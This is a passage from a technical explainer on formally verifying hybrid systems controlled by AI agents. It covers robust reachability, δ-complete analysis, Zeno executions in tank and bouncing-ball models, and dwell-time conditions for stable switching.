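If the system is robust, one of the searches must succeed. An unreachable target then stays unreachable under some small amount of noise, and the graph shows this once the cubes are small enough. If the system isn't robust, both searches may run forever. For the tank with a threshold of 40, every graph contains a path to a level below 20 cm, however small the cubes, even though no exact run reaches such a level. The general method therefore doesn't show that this tank is safe, although simple arithmetic does.

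Noise alone doesn't make reachability decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani showed this by adding a quantity h to a system that simulates a computer. Without noise, h stays at its starting value of 2. With noise smaller than ε, h can fall by almost ε at each step, so it can reach 1 after roughly 1/ε steps, and a new rule then sends the system to the target. If the simulated computer halts before that, the run ends without reaching the target. For any computer that halts, a small enough ε makes h fall too slowly to reach 1 in time. The target is therefore reachable under arbitrarily small noise exactly when the computer never halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every computer.

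The theorem for robust systems also requires a bounded state space. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports a proof by Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu that differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides can simulate a computer despite noise if their variables can grow without limit. Such a system can store a large number as a large value, so it doesn't need tiny fractions. Water levels and temperatures have physical limits, so this exception matters little for most plants. For piecewise-constant systems, Asarin and Bouajjani also assume a minimum time between two visits to the same region.

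### Why these results are consistent

Henzinger and Raskin found that reachability stays undecidable, while Asarin and Bouajjani found that it becomes decidable. A small example shows how both can be right. In it, x starts at 0 and rises at rate 1 for at most one second, and an alarm can sound whenever x meets some condition. The reachability question is whether the alarm can ever sound.

| Condition for the alarm | Exact system | With tubes | Under arbitrarily small noise |
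|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| x ≥ 1 | yes | no | yes |
| x > 1 | no | no | yes |
| x ≥ 2 | no | no | no |

Only one run reaches x = 1, and it takes the full second. If the alarm had to sound any earlier, x would still be below 1. No possible run goes above 1, so this run has no neighbours on that side and tube acceptance discards it. Noise instead adds runs, so x can exceed 1 however small ε is. If ε is 0.01, x can get to almost 1.01.

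The theorems also cover different systems. Henzinger and Raskin's result is about all rectangular automata, whereas Asarin and Bouajjani's algorithm is guaranteed to stop only when the exact and noisy answers agree. That guarantee doesn't cover the alarm with the condition x > 1, or an automaton that simulates an endless computation and needs ever finer timing. In such an automaton, any fixed amount of noise eventually exceeds the slack in the timing, and may then corrupt a stored number and lead the automaton to a mode it would never enter otherwise.

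For safety, adding runs is better than discarding them. If x = 1 means that a tank overflows, the exact system can overflow, but tube acceptance would discard the runs in which it does. A proof that no tube leads to an accident therefore does not prove that the system is safe.

### Loosening every condition by a fixed amount

Robustness involves noise that can be as small as one likes. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, instead let the user choose a tolerance δ. Their method loosens every condition in the model by δ, including the flows, guards, staying conditions and starting states, as well as the definition of "unsafe". With δ = 0.1, for example, the guard x ≥ 70 becomes x ≥ 69.9. The algorithm then gives one of two answers:

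- "Safe" means that the original system can't reach an unsafe state within a given number of jumps and a given time per mode.
- "δ-unsafe" means that the loosened system can reach a loosened unsafe state within those limits.

A "safe" answer is exact. When both answers are true, the algorithm may give either. In the example above, with δ = 0.1, it must answer "safe" if the unsafe states are x ≥ 2 and "δ-unsafe" if they are x ≥ 1. If they are x > 1, it may give either.

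Gao and colleagues proved that this problem is decidable for a very wide range of systems. The flows can involve polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and the solutions of most ordinary differential equations. The state space must be bounded, and if a flow allows several paths from the same starting point, the staying condition must at each moment hold on all of them or on none. The tank meets the second requirement because its staying conditions depend only on the clock. By contrast, the exact problem is undecidable even for some simple hybrid automata with the same limits on time and jumps.

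Their program, dReach, analysed a quadcopter with up to three jumps. It took 13.8 seconds to find that the loosened model could reach one target, and 2.8 seconds to prove that the original model couldn't reach another. dReach took 135 seconds on a model of abnormal heart rhythm with 23 jumps. But it failed to finish in reasonable time on a system of only three equations, which another program handled efficiently. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the precision and with the size of the model.

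Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat a δ-unsafe system as unsafe, since real systems always experience small disturbances. This is convincing if δ is smaller than the plant's actual disturbances. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 2.5 cm, an accident that needs an error of only 0.01 cm is a real danger. If δ is larger than the actual disturbances, the δ-unsafe result may be a false alarm, and the engineer can repeat the check with a smaller δ.

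For an agent, the limit on jumps is a greater drawback. In the quick tank, each reading and each call that takes effect counts as a jump, so 23 jumps cover about 45 seconds. Proving that an agent is safe for months requires either an enormous number of jumps or an argument that has no time limit.

### Two theorems from 2026

Two recent results do without the time limit. In February 2026, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, proved a completeness theorem for differential dynamic logic, a formal language for stating and proving claims about hybrid systems. They defined a class of robust reachability statements and showed that every true statement in it has a proof. The statements must meet these conditions:

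- Each flow is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a polynomial with rational coefficients.
- Claims use strict inequalities, such as x > 50, and assumptions use non-strict ones, such as x ≥ 50. When a statement claims that some run reaches a target, guards along that run can't test whether x is exactly 50, but they can test whether it lies between 49.9 and 50.1.
- "For every" refers to a closed, bounded range of values.
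- Loops may repeat any number of times, and time may be unlimited, but only in claims that some run reaches a target. A claim about all runs can't contain a loop, and the quantities in it must stay within fixed bounds while they change.
- The statement leaves no variable unspecified.

Suppose the tank fills at exactly 2 cm/s and drains at exactly 3 cm/s. The class then includes the statement "from every starting level between 30 and 90 cm, some sequence of valve commands brings the level strictly between 59 and 61 cm".

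The proof works because the inequalities are strict. A run that reaches the target does so with a little room to spare, so a sequence of short straight steps that stays close enough to the true path also reaches it. Because the ranges are bounded, one maximum number of loop repetitions is enough for all starting values. The ban on loops in claims about all runs is unavoidable. A loop that starts at zero and keeps adding one passes through every natural number, so claims about all its runs could express statements about all natural numbers, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

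A program that tries all possible proofs will therefore eventually confirm every true claim in the class, but it may run forever on a false one. If an agent's permitted calls could overflow the tank by even a small margin, and the model meets the conditions, the program would eventually prove it. But it can't prove that no number of calls can overflow the tank. While one tool call stays in force, the plant might follow a single differential equation. For such a plant, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2025) showed in *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* that a search for proofs can decide both safety and reachability, if the properties are robust.

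The other result concerns how hard it is to decide reachability for robust systems. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) considers systems that move from state to state in discrete steps inside a closed box with rational bounds. The rule for each step must be computable in polynomial time, and it may magnify the difference between two states by at most a fixed factor. The system must also be polynomially robust, meaning that there is a polynomial q such that, for points whose description has length n, noise of size 2^(−q(n)) doesn't change which points are reachable. The input includes the required precision, 2^(−p), with p written as a string of p marks, so higher precision makes the input longer.

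Blanc and Bournez showed that polynomial memory is enough for such systems. If a plant has three quantities and each is divided into 2²⁰ intervals, there are about 10¹⁸ cubes, too many for most computers to store. But 60 bits are enough to identify one cube. A program can therefore search for a path while storing only a modest number of cubes at a time, though the search may still take impractically long.

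Blanc proved that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, and therefore PSPACE-complete, like reachability for timed automata. The proof simulates a computer with limited memory and encodes the memory's contents in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. If the memory has S cells, the encodings of different contents are at least 4^(−(S+1)) apart, so noise much smaller than this gap can't cause one to be mistaken for another. With unlimited memory there is no smallest gap, so the same construction is no longer robust. Blanc obtained similar results for arbitrary real inputs and for continuous-time systems. However, the theorem is about dynamical systems in general and doesn't apply directly to every hybrid automaton.

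### Whether one can know in advance that a system is robust

Blanc's theorem and Asarin and Bouajjani's both assume that the system is robust, but no program can check this assumption for every system. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* gives Fränzle's definition: a system with a bounded state space is robust if it is unsafe, or if it remains safe under some amount of noise. Suppose a program could always tell whether a system is robust. Any system it found not to be robust would be safe, because every unsafe system counts as robust. The algorithm for robust systems would determine whether each of the others was safe. Together, the two programs would decide safety for every system in the class, which is impossible when safety is undecidable for that class.

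Asarin and Bouajjani left open which conditions on the form of a model would guarantee robustness. The strict inequalities that Abou El Wafa and Platzer use guarantee it for claims that a system can reach a target, but not for claims that it stays safe over unlimited time.

An engineer can avoid the question by choosing a noise level that the plant should withstand. Blanc and Bournez's proof contains a test for systems that move in discrete steps within a bounded box. Suppose one step magnifies differences between states by at most a factor K, and the chosen noise level is ε. The test covers the box with regions of radius less than ε/(2K + 2) and searches the graph of possible moves between them. If no path leads to the target, the target is unreachable, even with a little noise. If there is a path, noise of size ε can take the system to the target. The search covers runs of any length, and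 it always ends because the graph is finite.

A sharp threshold has no such factor K, because two nearly identical readings can lead to opposite tool calls. A path in the graph may then be a false alarm. But if the graph includes every step that any state in a region can take, the absence of a path still proves that the system is safe.

Engineers can also design for robustness. The interface described earlier, which closes the valve at 85 cm or above and opens it below 40 cm, leaves no margin for error because the level can fall to exactly 20 cm. Closing the valve at 83 cm or above and opening it below 42 cm keeps the level between 22 and 98 cm, and the tank remains safe even if every rate is wrong by up to 0.4 cm/s. The agent can still make any call when the reading is between 42 and 83 cm.

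## Zeno executions: infinitely many switches in finite time

A safety proof covers only what happens in the model. In some models time never gets past a certain moment, so the proof covers nothing the plant does after that. One cause is a Zeno execution, a run with infinitely many jumps in a finite time. It is named after Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher whose paradoxes of motion include a race between Achilles and a tortoise.

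Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (2008), in *Hybrid Systems*, call a run Zeno if it makes infinitely many jumps in a finite total time. This total, called the Zeno time, is the sum d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …, where d₁ is the time before the first jump, d₂ is the time between the first and second jumps, and so on. A model is Zeno if at least one of its runs is.

The standard example is a bouncing ball. Suppose it leaves the floor at 5 m/s and gravity is 10 m/s², so its first flight lasts one second. Each bounce is a jump that reverses the ball's direction and halves its speed (a coefficient of restitution of one half), which also halves the time of the next flight. The flights last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 seconds and so on, which add up to 2 seconds. The tenth flight ends after 1.998 seconds and the twentieth after 1.999998 seconds. A real ball comes to rest, but in the model infinitely many bounces take place before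 the two seconds are up, and the ball never reaches the 2-second mark after any finite number of them.

### Behaviour that resembles a Zeno execution

| Behaviour | Jumps in a finite time | What happens to time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast switching | Finitely many | It continues |
| Several jumps at one instant | Finitely many | It continues |
| Deadlock | Finitely many | It stops, because no step is possible |
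| Zeno execution | Infinitely many | It never passes the Zeno time |

Engineers call very fast switching "chattering". A relay that switches 1,000 times a second soon wears out, but its execution is not Zeno, because it makes only 60,000 jumps a minute. Some theorists also use "chattering" for Zeno executions in which no time passes between jumps.

Several jumps can happen at the same instant. For example, a tool call may close a valve and set off an alarm. This is harmless if the number of jumps is finite. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a light that turns off as soon as it is on, and on as soon as it is off. Infinitely many jumps then happen at the same instant, and the model does not determine whether the light is on.

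A deadlock also stops time. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, give an example in which x rises at rate 1, the staying condition is x ≤ 1 and the only guard is x ≥ 2. When x reaches 1, the system can neither wait nor jump. A program can detect a deadlock by searching for reachable states with no next step. This search misses Zeno runs because they always have a next step.

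### Two tanks and one hose

For the ball, the model stops at about the right place, since a real ball would be still by then. An example from Alur and Henzinger's *Modularity for timed and hybrid systems* (1997) is more troubling. Two tanks each lose 1/2 unit of water per second, and one hose supplies 3/4 unit per second to one tank at a time. Both tanks start at level 1, with the hose in tank 1. In the model, an agent instantly moves the hose to a tank whenever that tank's level reaches 0. The safety property is that neither level falls below 0. A negative level would represent water that the tank should have supplied but didn't have.

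The tank with the hose gains 1/4 unit per second while the other loses 1/2.

| Move | Time (s) | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 7.625 | 0.094 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 7.813 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 7.906 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.023 |

After the second move, each wait is half as long as the one before. The total water level starts at 2 and falls by 1/2 + 1/2 − 3/4 = 1/4 unit per second wherever the hose is, so the times of the moves converge to 2 ÷ 1/4 = 8 seconds. Lygeros and colleagues derive the general formula: the Zeno time is the total starting level divided by the difference between total outflow and inflow. It applies when the hose supplies more than either tank loses but less than both lose together.

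The safety proof shows that both levels stay at or above 0 in every run. While the hose is in tank 1, that tank's level rises, and the staying condition keeps tank 2's level from going below 0. The same holds with the tanks exchanged, and moving the hose changes neither level. A verifier that reports "safe" is therefore correct about the model. But the tanks together lose 1 unit per second and receive only 3/4, so one of the real tanks must run dry.

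The proof holds only because time in the model never passes 8 seconds. One could also prove that both tanks are full after 9 seconds, since no run lasts that long. Lygeros and colleagues warn that for Zeno models, "induction and reachability proofs become suspect".

The problem also affects programs that construct controllers. A program searching for a rule that keeps both levels at or above 0 could return this one, because moving the hose faster and faster satisfies the requirement. Lygeros and colleagues describe this as the controller "cheating" by making time converge. Sometimes the optimal controller is itself Zeno. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry give the example of steering an object to a target with limited acceleration while minimizing its accumulated squared distance from the target. The optimal solution switches between full acceleration in one direction and the other infinitely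 often in a finite time, which control theorists call Fuller's phenomenon.

### Adding the time a move takes

Suppose each move of the hose takes 0.1 seconds. During the move, water still flows into the old tank and the agent can't make another call. The agent allows for the delay by calling when a tank's level falls to 0.05, so that the hose arrives just as the level reaches 0.

The first six moves finish exactly at the times in the table. Tank 2 then needs the hose back within 0.094 seconds, but the seventh move takes 0.1 seconds. Tank 2 runs dry at 7.906 seconds, about 0.006 seconds before the hose arrives. This model allows at most ten moves per second, so it has no Zeno runs. Its time continues past 8 seconds, and a verifier can find the failure.

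With a latency of 0.01 seconds and a call at level 0.005, the agent keeps up for ten moves and fails on the eleventh, at 7.994 seconds. Calling earlier doesn't help either. By 8 seconds the total is 0, so no latency, reserve or switching rule can keep both tanks supplied after that.

### Counting only runs in which time continues

One remedy is to ignore Zeno runs and require safety only of runs in which time grows without limit. This works well if the system could leave a Zeno run at any point and let time continue. For example, if a model allows an agent to make a call at any moment, one possible run has calls after 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 of a second and so on. But the agent could also wait after any of these calls, so every state on the Zeno run also lies on an ordinary run, and ignoring the Zeno run leaves the reachable set unchanged.

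*Analysis of Zeno behaviors in a class of hybrid systems* calls a system strongly Zeno if all its runs are Zeno. The original two-tank model is strongly Zeno, so the remedy leaves it with no runs, which makes any claim about every run trivially true. Before using this remedy, an engineer therefore has to show that each finite run can continue for an unlimited time.

Alur and Henzinger turned this into a requirement on each component of a system, called receptiveness. A component is receptive if it can let time grow without limit no matter what the other components do. They treat this as a game between the component and its environment. For components with only clocks, they give an exponential-time algorithm that decides which side wins, and for linear hybrid components they give a symbolic procedure. The hose agent isn't receptive, because draining tanks can force it to move the hose ever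 faster. This check is useful because an agent and a plant that are each harmless alone can produce Zeno executions when combined.

### Adding delay or hysteresis

Another remedy, regularization, changes the model so that infinitely many jumps no longer fit into a finite time. One example is the latency added to the hose. Another is hysteresis, where the system must change by some minimum amount before it can switch back. In *On the regularization of Zeno hybrid automata* (1999), Johansson, Egerstedt and colleagues used such changes to continue Zeno runs past the Zeno time, and found that different changes can lead to different continuations.

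Suppose tank 1 loses 0.4 units per second and tank 2 loses 0.6, with the same hose. Once both levels are below 0, the agent keeps moving the hose back and forth.

- If every move takes the same short time, each tank has the hose half the time and receives 0.375 units per second. Tank 1 falls by 0.025 per second and tank 2 by 0.225.
- If the hose instead moves whenever the tank without it has dropped by a fixed small amount, tank 2 drops faster and gets the hose 60% of the time. Tank 1 then falls by 0.1 per second and tank 2 by 0.15.

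Making the delay or the drop smaller doesn't bring these answers closer together. There is too little water in both models, but they differ on how badly each tank is affected. If tank 1 cools a machine, its shortage appears four times smaller in the first model than in the second. So the engineer should use the delays of the real hose and agent, rather than any small number that lets the software finish. For the ball, by contrast, Lygeros and colleagues found that a short delay at each bounce and a stiff, springy floor both lead to a state of rest.

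Regularization also takes computing time. Vašíček and colleagues removed Zeno behaviour from a two-tank model by requiring the hose to stay in each tank for a minimum time. Their reasoning program took longer when this minimum was shorter, because it had to work through more moves. Working forwards from one move to the next cut the time from 30 minutes to 10 seconds. When they gave the bouncing ball a minimum flight time, it fell through the floor because it had to keep flying after reaching it. They suggested making the ball stop once a bounce is shorter than the minimum.

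A regularized controller can still work well in practice. In *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata*, Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry (1999) studied a mobile robot whose controller switches between distinct behaviours and can be Zeno. They regularized the controller by adding modes, and in experiments the robot performed about as well as one that blends its behaviours.

### Continuing past the Zeno time

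*Beyond Zeno* (Zheng, Lee and Ames, 2006) argues that a Zeno model describes the plant incompletely and that modellers should supply the missing part. Its method examines each cycle of jumps for states from which the system can complete the whole cycle and return to the same state. At such a state, infinitely many jumps could happen at one instant, so the method adds a new mode there, which the system enters at the Zeno time.

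In the ball's new mode, the ball lies still on the floor. In the new mode for the two tanks, both levels have reached 0 and the hose in effect supplies both tanks at once. If each gets half the water, both levels fall by 1/8 unit per second. The run then continues past 8 seconds, and a verifier finds the failure.

The method finds where a new mode belongs but can't always determine its flow. The equal split is an assumption, which Zheng and colleagues call "one possible scenario". The choice is easier for mechanical systems with impacts, such as the ball, because the laws of mechanics give them a single continuation. *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems* (2015) uses this fact.

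Sometimes the model specifies what happens after infinitely many switches, but the verifier misses it because the usual reachable set includes only states reached in finitely many steps. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a ball that gets a kick whenever it stops. Suppose the ball starts upward at 5 m/s, as in the earlier example, and the kick sends it up at 10 m/s. The ball first rises 1.25 m, then less after each bounce. It stops only after infinitely many bounces, so the usual reachable set includes neither the stop nor the kick. A verifier using that set would conclude that the ball never rises above 1.25 m, but after two seconds the kick sends it up to 5 m.

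Moggi and colleagues propose a larger set that also includes the states that runs approach but never reach, and everything that can follow from those states. This set contains every state that the system reaches in finite time, but it can cause false alarms. For example, it counts a tank as empty if the tank drains ever more slowly but never quite empties. It also doesn't reveal the failure of the two tanks. It adds the state in which both levels are 0, but that state is still safe, and the original model allows only further moves of the hose from there.

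### Testing a model for Zeno runs

A model whose modes and jumps form no cycle can't be Zeno, because every run has only finitely many jumps. This rarely helps with agents, since an agent that can both open and close a valve creates a cycle. A model is certainly Zeno if it can reach a state from which a cycle of jumps returns to that state without any time passing.

Johansson's *Zeno Hybrid Automata* gives a more useful condition. If jumps leave all continuous quantities unchanged and happen only at the edges of the staying conditions, a Zeno run that keeps switching between modes must approach a point where the edges for those modes meet. For the two tanks, the edges meet where both levels are 0. If an agent closes a valve at 83 cm and opens it at 42 cm, the edges are 41 cm apart, so the model isn't Zeno even if calls take effect instantly.

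Complete tests for Zeno behavior exist for some classes of hybrid systems. *Analysis of Zeno behaviors in a class of hybrid systems* gives necessary and sufficient conditions when rates are constant or bounded. For timed automata, deciding whether a Zeno run exists is PSPACE-complete, like reachability. But Herbreteau and Srivathsan's *Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect* (2011) shows that detection becomes harder when a verifier groups clock values coarsely, as fast verifiers do.

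Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2006 that no general test for Zeno executions was available or in sight, and researchers are still adding partial ones. *Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras* (2026) compares a system with a timer whose successive countdowns shrink by a fixed factor. If the waits between the system's jumps shrink at least as fast, infinitely many jumps fit into a finite time. For the two tanks, the factor is one half.

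Automatic warnings can miss the most dangerous cases. Vašíček and colleagues built a detector for reasoning that loops because no minimum time separates two events, as when an account fee falls due immediately after a withdrawal. It caught all their examples of this kind, but it can't detect true Zeno behaviour, where the waits between events keep shrinking, as they do for the ball and the two tanks.

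An engineer can also test whether time advances before checking anything else. *Non-null Infinitesimal Micro-steps* (2012) describes a program that took 85 seconds to establish that no run of a manufacturing system model was Zeno. A simpler check is to add a clock that no jump resets and test whether it can reach, say, ten seconds. In the two-tank model it can't, because the total level after t seconds is 2 − t/4 and neither level can be negative, so t can't exceed 8. If the clock does reach ten seconds, that shows only that some runs last that long, and others may still be Zeno.

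### Whether a real agent can be Zeno

Every tool call takes time, which suggests that real agents can't be Zeno. The heater agent, for instance, made fewer than six calls a minute. Zhang, Johansson and colleagues (2001) write in *Zeno hybrid systems* that physical systems don't show Zeno behaviour, but that models of them can, because models simplify.

A verifier checks the model, and modellers often leave out short delays on purpose. Zheng and colleagues explain that treating fast changes as instantaneous makes a hybrid model quicker to simulate. But leaving out even a 50-millisecond latency, for a tank that takes minutes to drain, can produce a proof like the one for the two tanks, in which the levels are safe only because time stops. For the same reason, a simulator that pauses the plant while the agent computes would never get the two tanks past 8 seconds, however many calls the agent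 made.

The objection does suggest a good precaution, including the agent's shortest possible latency in the model. The agent in the earlier single-tank example reads the level only once every T seconds, so its model isn't Zeno and its safety proof still holds. However, this precaution limits only the agent's jumps. Colliding parts, a float valve or an interface that reacts instantly to a reading can still make the model Zeno.

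A Zeno run may also indicate a real fault. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) compares it to a modelled temperature that rises to infinity in a finite time. No real temperature does that, but the result is a sign of a serious failure. In the two-tank model, the hose's ever faster moves indicate that it supplies too little water. The tanks need a hose that delivers at least 1 unit per second, and no rule for moving the present one can make up the shortfall.

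## Switching too often: dwell time, delay and hysteresis

An agent can also do harm with finitely many switches. Even if either of two controllers would bring the plant to its target if left alone, switching between them at the wrong moments can drive the plant further and further away. An agent may do this while trying to do its job well. Eslami and Yu point out that always choosing the controller that looks best at the moment can cause too much switching. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who changes a patient's treatment before the previous one has had time to work.

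### Two stable modes, one unstable plant

A short example comes from TalTech's *Lecture6 Stability of Hybrid Systems*. Let x and y be the distances of two quantities from their targets, and x′ and y′ their rates of change per second. The plant has two modes:

- Mode 1: x′ = −x + 10y and y′ = −100x − y
- Mode 2: x′ = −x + 100y and y′ = −10x − y

In either mode alone, the point (x, y) spirals in towards the target and completes a turn about every 0.2 seconds. The spiral is tall and narrow in mode 1 and low and wide in mode 2. The slides' rule uses mode 2 when x and y have the same sign and mode 1 when their signs differ, so the plant switches every quarter turn.

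| Time (s) | (x, y) in mode 2 throughout | (x, y) with switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.05 | (3.0, 0) | (3.0, 0) |
| 0.10 | (0, −0.91) | (0, −9.1) |
| 0.15 | (−2.7, 0) | (−27, 0) |
| 0.20 | (0, 0.82) | (0, 82) |

Mode 2 first stretches the state from 1 to 3.0 and then pulls it back in. The rule switches to mode 1 just after the stretching, and mode 1 stretches the state in the other direction.

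Stability depends on when the plant enters each mode as well as how often it switches. With the two modes swapped in the rule, the plant switches just as often, but each quarter turn shrinks the distance to 30% of what it was. Course slides from TU Delft show that a plant alternating extremely fast between two modes, with equal time in each, behaves like their average. Here the average is stable, but some other pairs of stable modes have an unstable average. An engineer who can't predict when an agent will switch has to allow for the worst timing.

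### Stability and safety

A plant is stable if small deviations from the target stay small and die away. The theorems below establish a stronger property, exponential stability, which means that after t seconds the distance from the target is at most K·e^(−ωt) times the starting distance, for some fixed positive K and ω.

Stability and safety don't imply each other. The single tank with a threshold of 60 cm is safe, but its level never stops moving between 40 and 75 cm. Mode 2 alone is stable, but if x must stay below 2, a plant that starts at (0, 1) violates that limit within 0.05 seconds. The constant K connects the two properties. If K is 4 and the unsafe states are at least 10 units from the target, a plant that starts less than 2.5 units from the target stays safe.

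### How far apart the switches must be

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the plant moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction is one example. The function V₁ = 10x² + y² works for mode 1, and V₂ = x² + 10y² works for mode 2. In its own mode, each function falls at exactly twice its current value per second, so the decay rate γ is 2 per second.

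If a single function fell in both modes, the plant would be stable under any switching. No such function exists here, because one switching rule makes the plant diverge. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced multiple Lyapunov functions, one for each mode. It proved that a plant stays near its target if each mode's function is lower whenever that mode begins than when it last ended. The diverging run fails this test, since V₂ is 9.1 when the plant first leaves mode 2 and 820 when it returns.

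Branicky's test requires knowing the state at every switch. A simpler condition uses the number of switches instead, along with a jump factor, ν, which is the largest factor by which the value can grow when the plant changes mode and one function replaces the other. In the example, ν is 10 because V₁ is ten times V₂ wherever y is zero.

It also uses the average dwell time, τₐ, which Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), defined by a limit on the number of switches N in any period of T seconds:

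N ≤ N₀ + T/τₐ.

The chatter bound, N₀, allows short bursts of switching. With N₀ = 3 and τₐ = 10 seconds, an agent can switch at most nine times in any minute, but three of those switches can come almost together. A fixed dwell time would rule out such bursts and force the agent to keep even a badly chosen controller for the full interval. Hespanha and Morse note that in some nonlinear plants the state could grow to infinity before the interval ended.

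The condition for stability follows in four steps, where V is the function of whichever mode is active:

1. During t seconds without a switch, V shrinks at least by the factor e^(−γt).
2. At each switch, V grows at most by the factor ν.
3. After T seconds and N switches, V is therefore at most ν^N · e^(−γT) times its starting value.
4. Putting in the limit on N turns this into ν^(N₀) · e^(−(γ − ln ν/τₐ)T) times the starting value.

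The last expression shrinks to zero if

τₐ > ln ν / γ.

Hespanha and Morse proved that a long enough average dwell time exists for any finite set of stable linear modes, whatever the chatter bound. They didn't print this formula, but it follows from the conditions they used. The chatter bound doesn't affect whether the plant settles, but it does affect how far the plant may stray first, which can matter a great deal for safety. With ν = 2 and N₀ = 5, V can grow 32-fold, so the distance can grow roughly 5.7-fold.

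For the two modes above, the threshold is ln 10 / 2, or about 1.15 seconds. This is almost exact for the worst timing, since a rule that waits 1.14 seconds before each switch and switches just after the stretching still increases the distance by nearly 1% each time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The rule with the modes exchanged switches 20 times a second, far more often than the theorem allows, and still settles very quickly.

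*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives an example of a plant that is stable if every interval between switches is at least a certain length, but not if the intervals only average that length. So showing in simulation that an agent can switch safely if it always waits at least two seconds doesn't establish that it can safely switch every two seconds on average. The formula covers both cases, though Della Rossa and Tanwani found it stricter than necessary for a fixed minimum.

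### What adaptation and delay cost

In March 2026, Eslami and Yu extended the theorem to the higher levels on their scale of agency, and to delay. Their condition for stability is

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ/τ_σ + ln ν_c/τ_c.

| Term | What the agent does | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| L_θρ | Retunes a controller | ρ limits how fast the parameters change; L_θ measures how much this affects V |
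| L_dη | Revises goals or design | η and L_d play the same parts |
| βτ̄ | Acts late | τ̄ is the longest total delay; β is the cost per second of delay |
| ln ν_σ/τ_σ | Switches controllers | ν_σ is the jump factor; τ_σ is the average dwell time |
| ln ν_c/τ_c | Reconnects components | ν_c and τ_c play the same parts |

The left side of the condition is the plant's own decay rate, and every term on the right uses up part of it. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget. An agent that retunes its controller faster has to switch less often. Agents that share a plant also share the budget, so none of them can check the condition alone.

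If an agent does nothing but switch, and it switches late, the condition becomes τₐ > ln ν / (γ − βτ̄). Suppose γ is 0.5 per second, ν is 2, and each second of delay lowers the decay rate by 0.1 per second.

| Delay (s) | Remaining decay rate (per s) | Average dwell time must exceed (s) | Most switches per minute, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 43 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.73 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.31 | 25 |
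| 3 | 0.2 | 3.47 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6.93 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

As the delay increases, the required dwell time grows slowly at first and then steeply. At a delay of 5 seconds, the theorem gives no guarantee, even for an agent that never switches. Retuning has the same effect. If it lowers the decay rate by another 0.1 per second, an agent with a delay of 3 seconds needs an average dwell time of 6.93 seconds instead of 3.47.

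Delay reduces stability because a correction can arrive after the error has changed. In the simplest case, a controller reduces an error at a rate equal to a times the error's value τ seconds earlier. The error dies away only if a·τ is less than π/2. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies this classical result to agents. If a is 0.5 per second, the delay must be below 3.1 seconds. With a longer delay, the controller often keeps correcting for the old error after the sign has changed, which makes the new error larger. Eslami and Yu assume that a constant β for the effect of delay exists but don't derive it from the plant, so an engineer has to find it for each plant.

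The delay in choosing a controller doesn't always have to count against the budget. The basic theorem covers every switching pattern with a long enough average dwell time, including choices based on old readings. So if fast controllers read the plant directly and the language model only chooses between them, a slow choice doesn't reduce γ. Eslami and Yu cautiously add this delay to the total anyway. The delay does matter when the plant itself changes mode and needs a matching controller, because the old controller then runs for too long. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, had already found a condition that covers both late readings and late switches.

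### The simulations

Eslami and Yu tested their condition on a simulated plant with two quantities and two stable modes. The agent chose the mode from the sign of the first quantity. They estimated γ as 0.609 per second and ν as 2.2, which gives a dwell-time threshold of 1.30 seconds without delay or adaptation. In the simulation, the boundary between stable and unstable runs was near 1.2 seconds, and it rose steadily as they added delay. With their estimate of β, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the required dwell time to 2.2 seconds, and the theorem no longer guarantees stability once the delay reaches about 0.24 seconds. It therefore gives no guarantee for this plant if the feedback loop includes a language model that takes several seconds to answer.

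The match between 1.30 and 1.2 seconds is weaker evidence than it looks. The caption to their stability map puts the boundary near 1.35 seconds, which would mean some runs were unstable where the formula predicts stability. They also took γ from the matrix of the slower mode, but the equation they simulated has an extra feedback term that acts after the delay. When the delay is zero, this term slows the mode's decay from 0.61 to about 0.10 per second, so the prediction of 1.30 seconds is for a somewhat different plant from the one they simulated.

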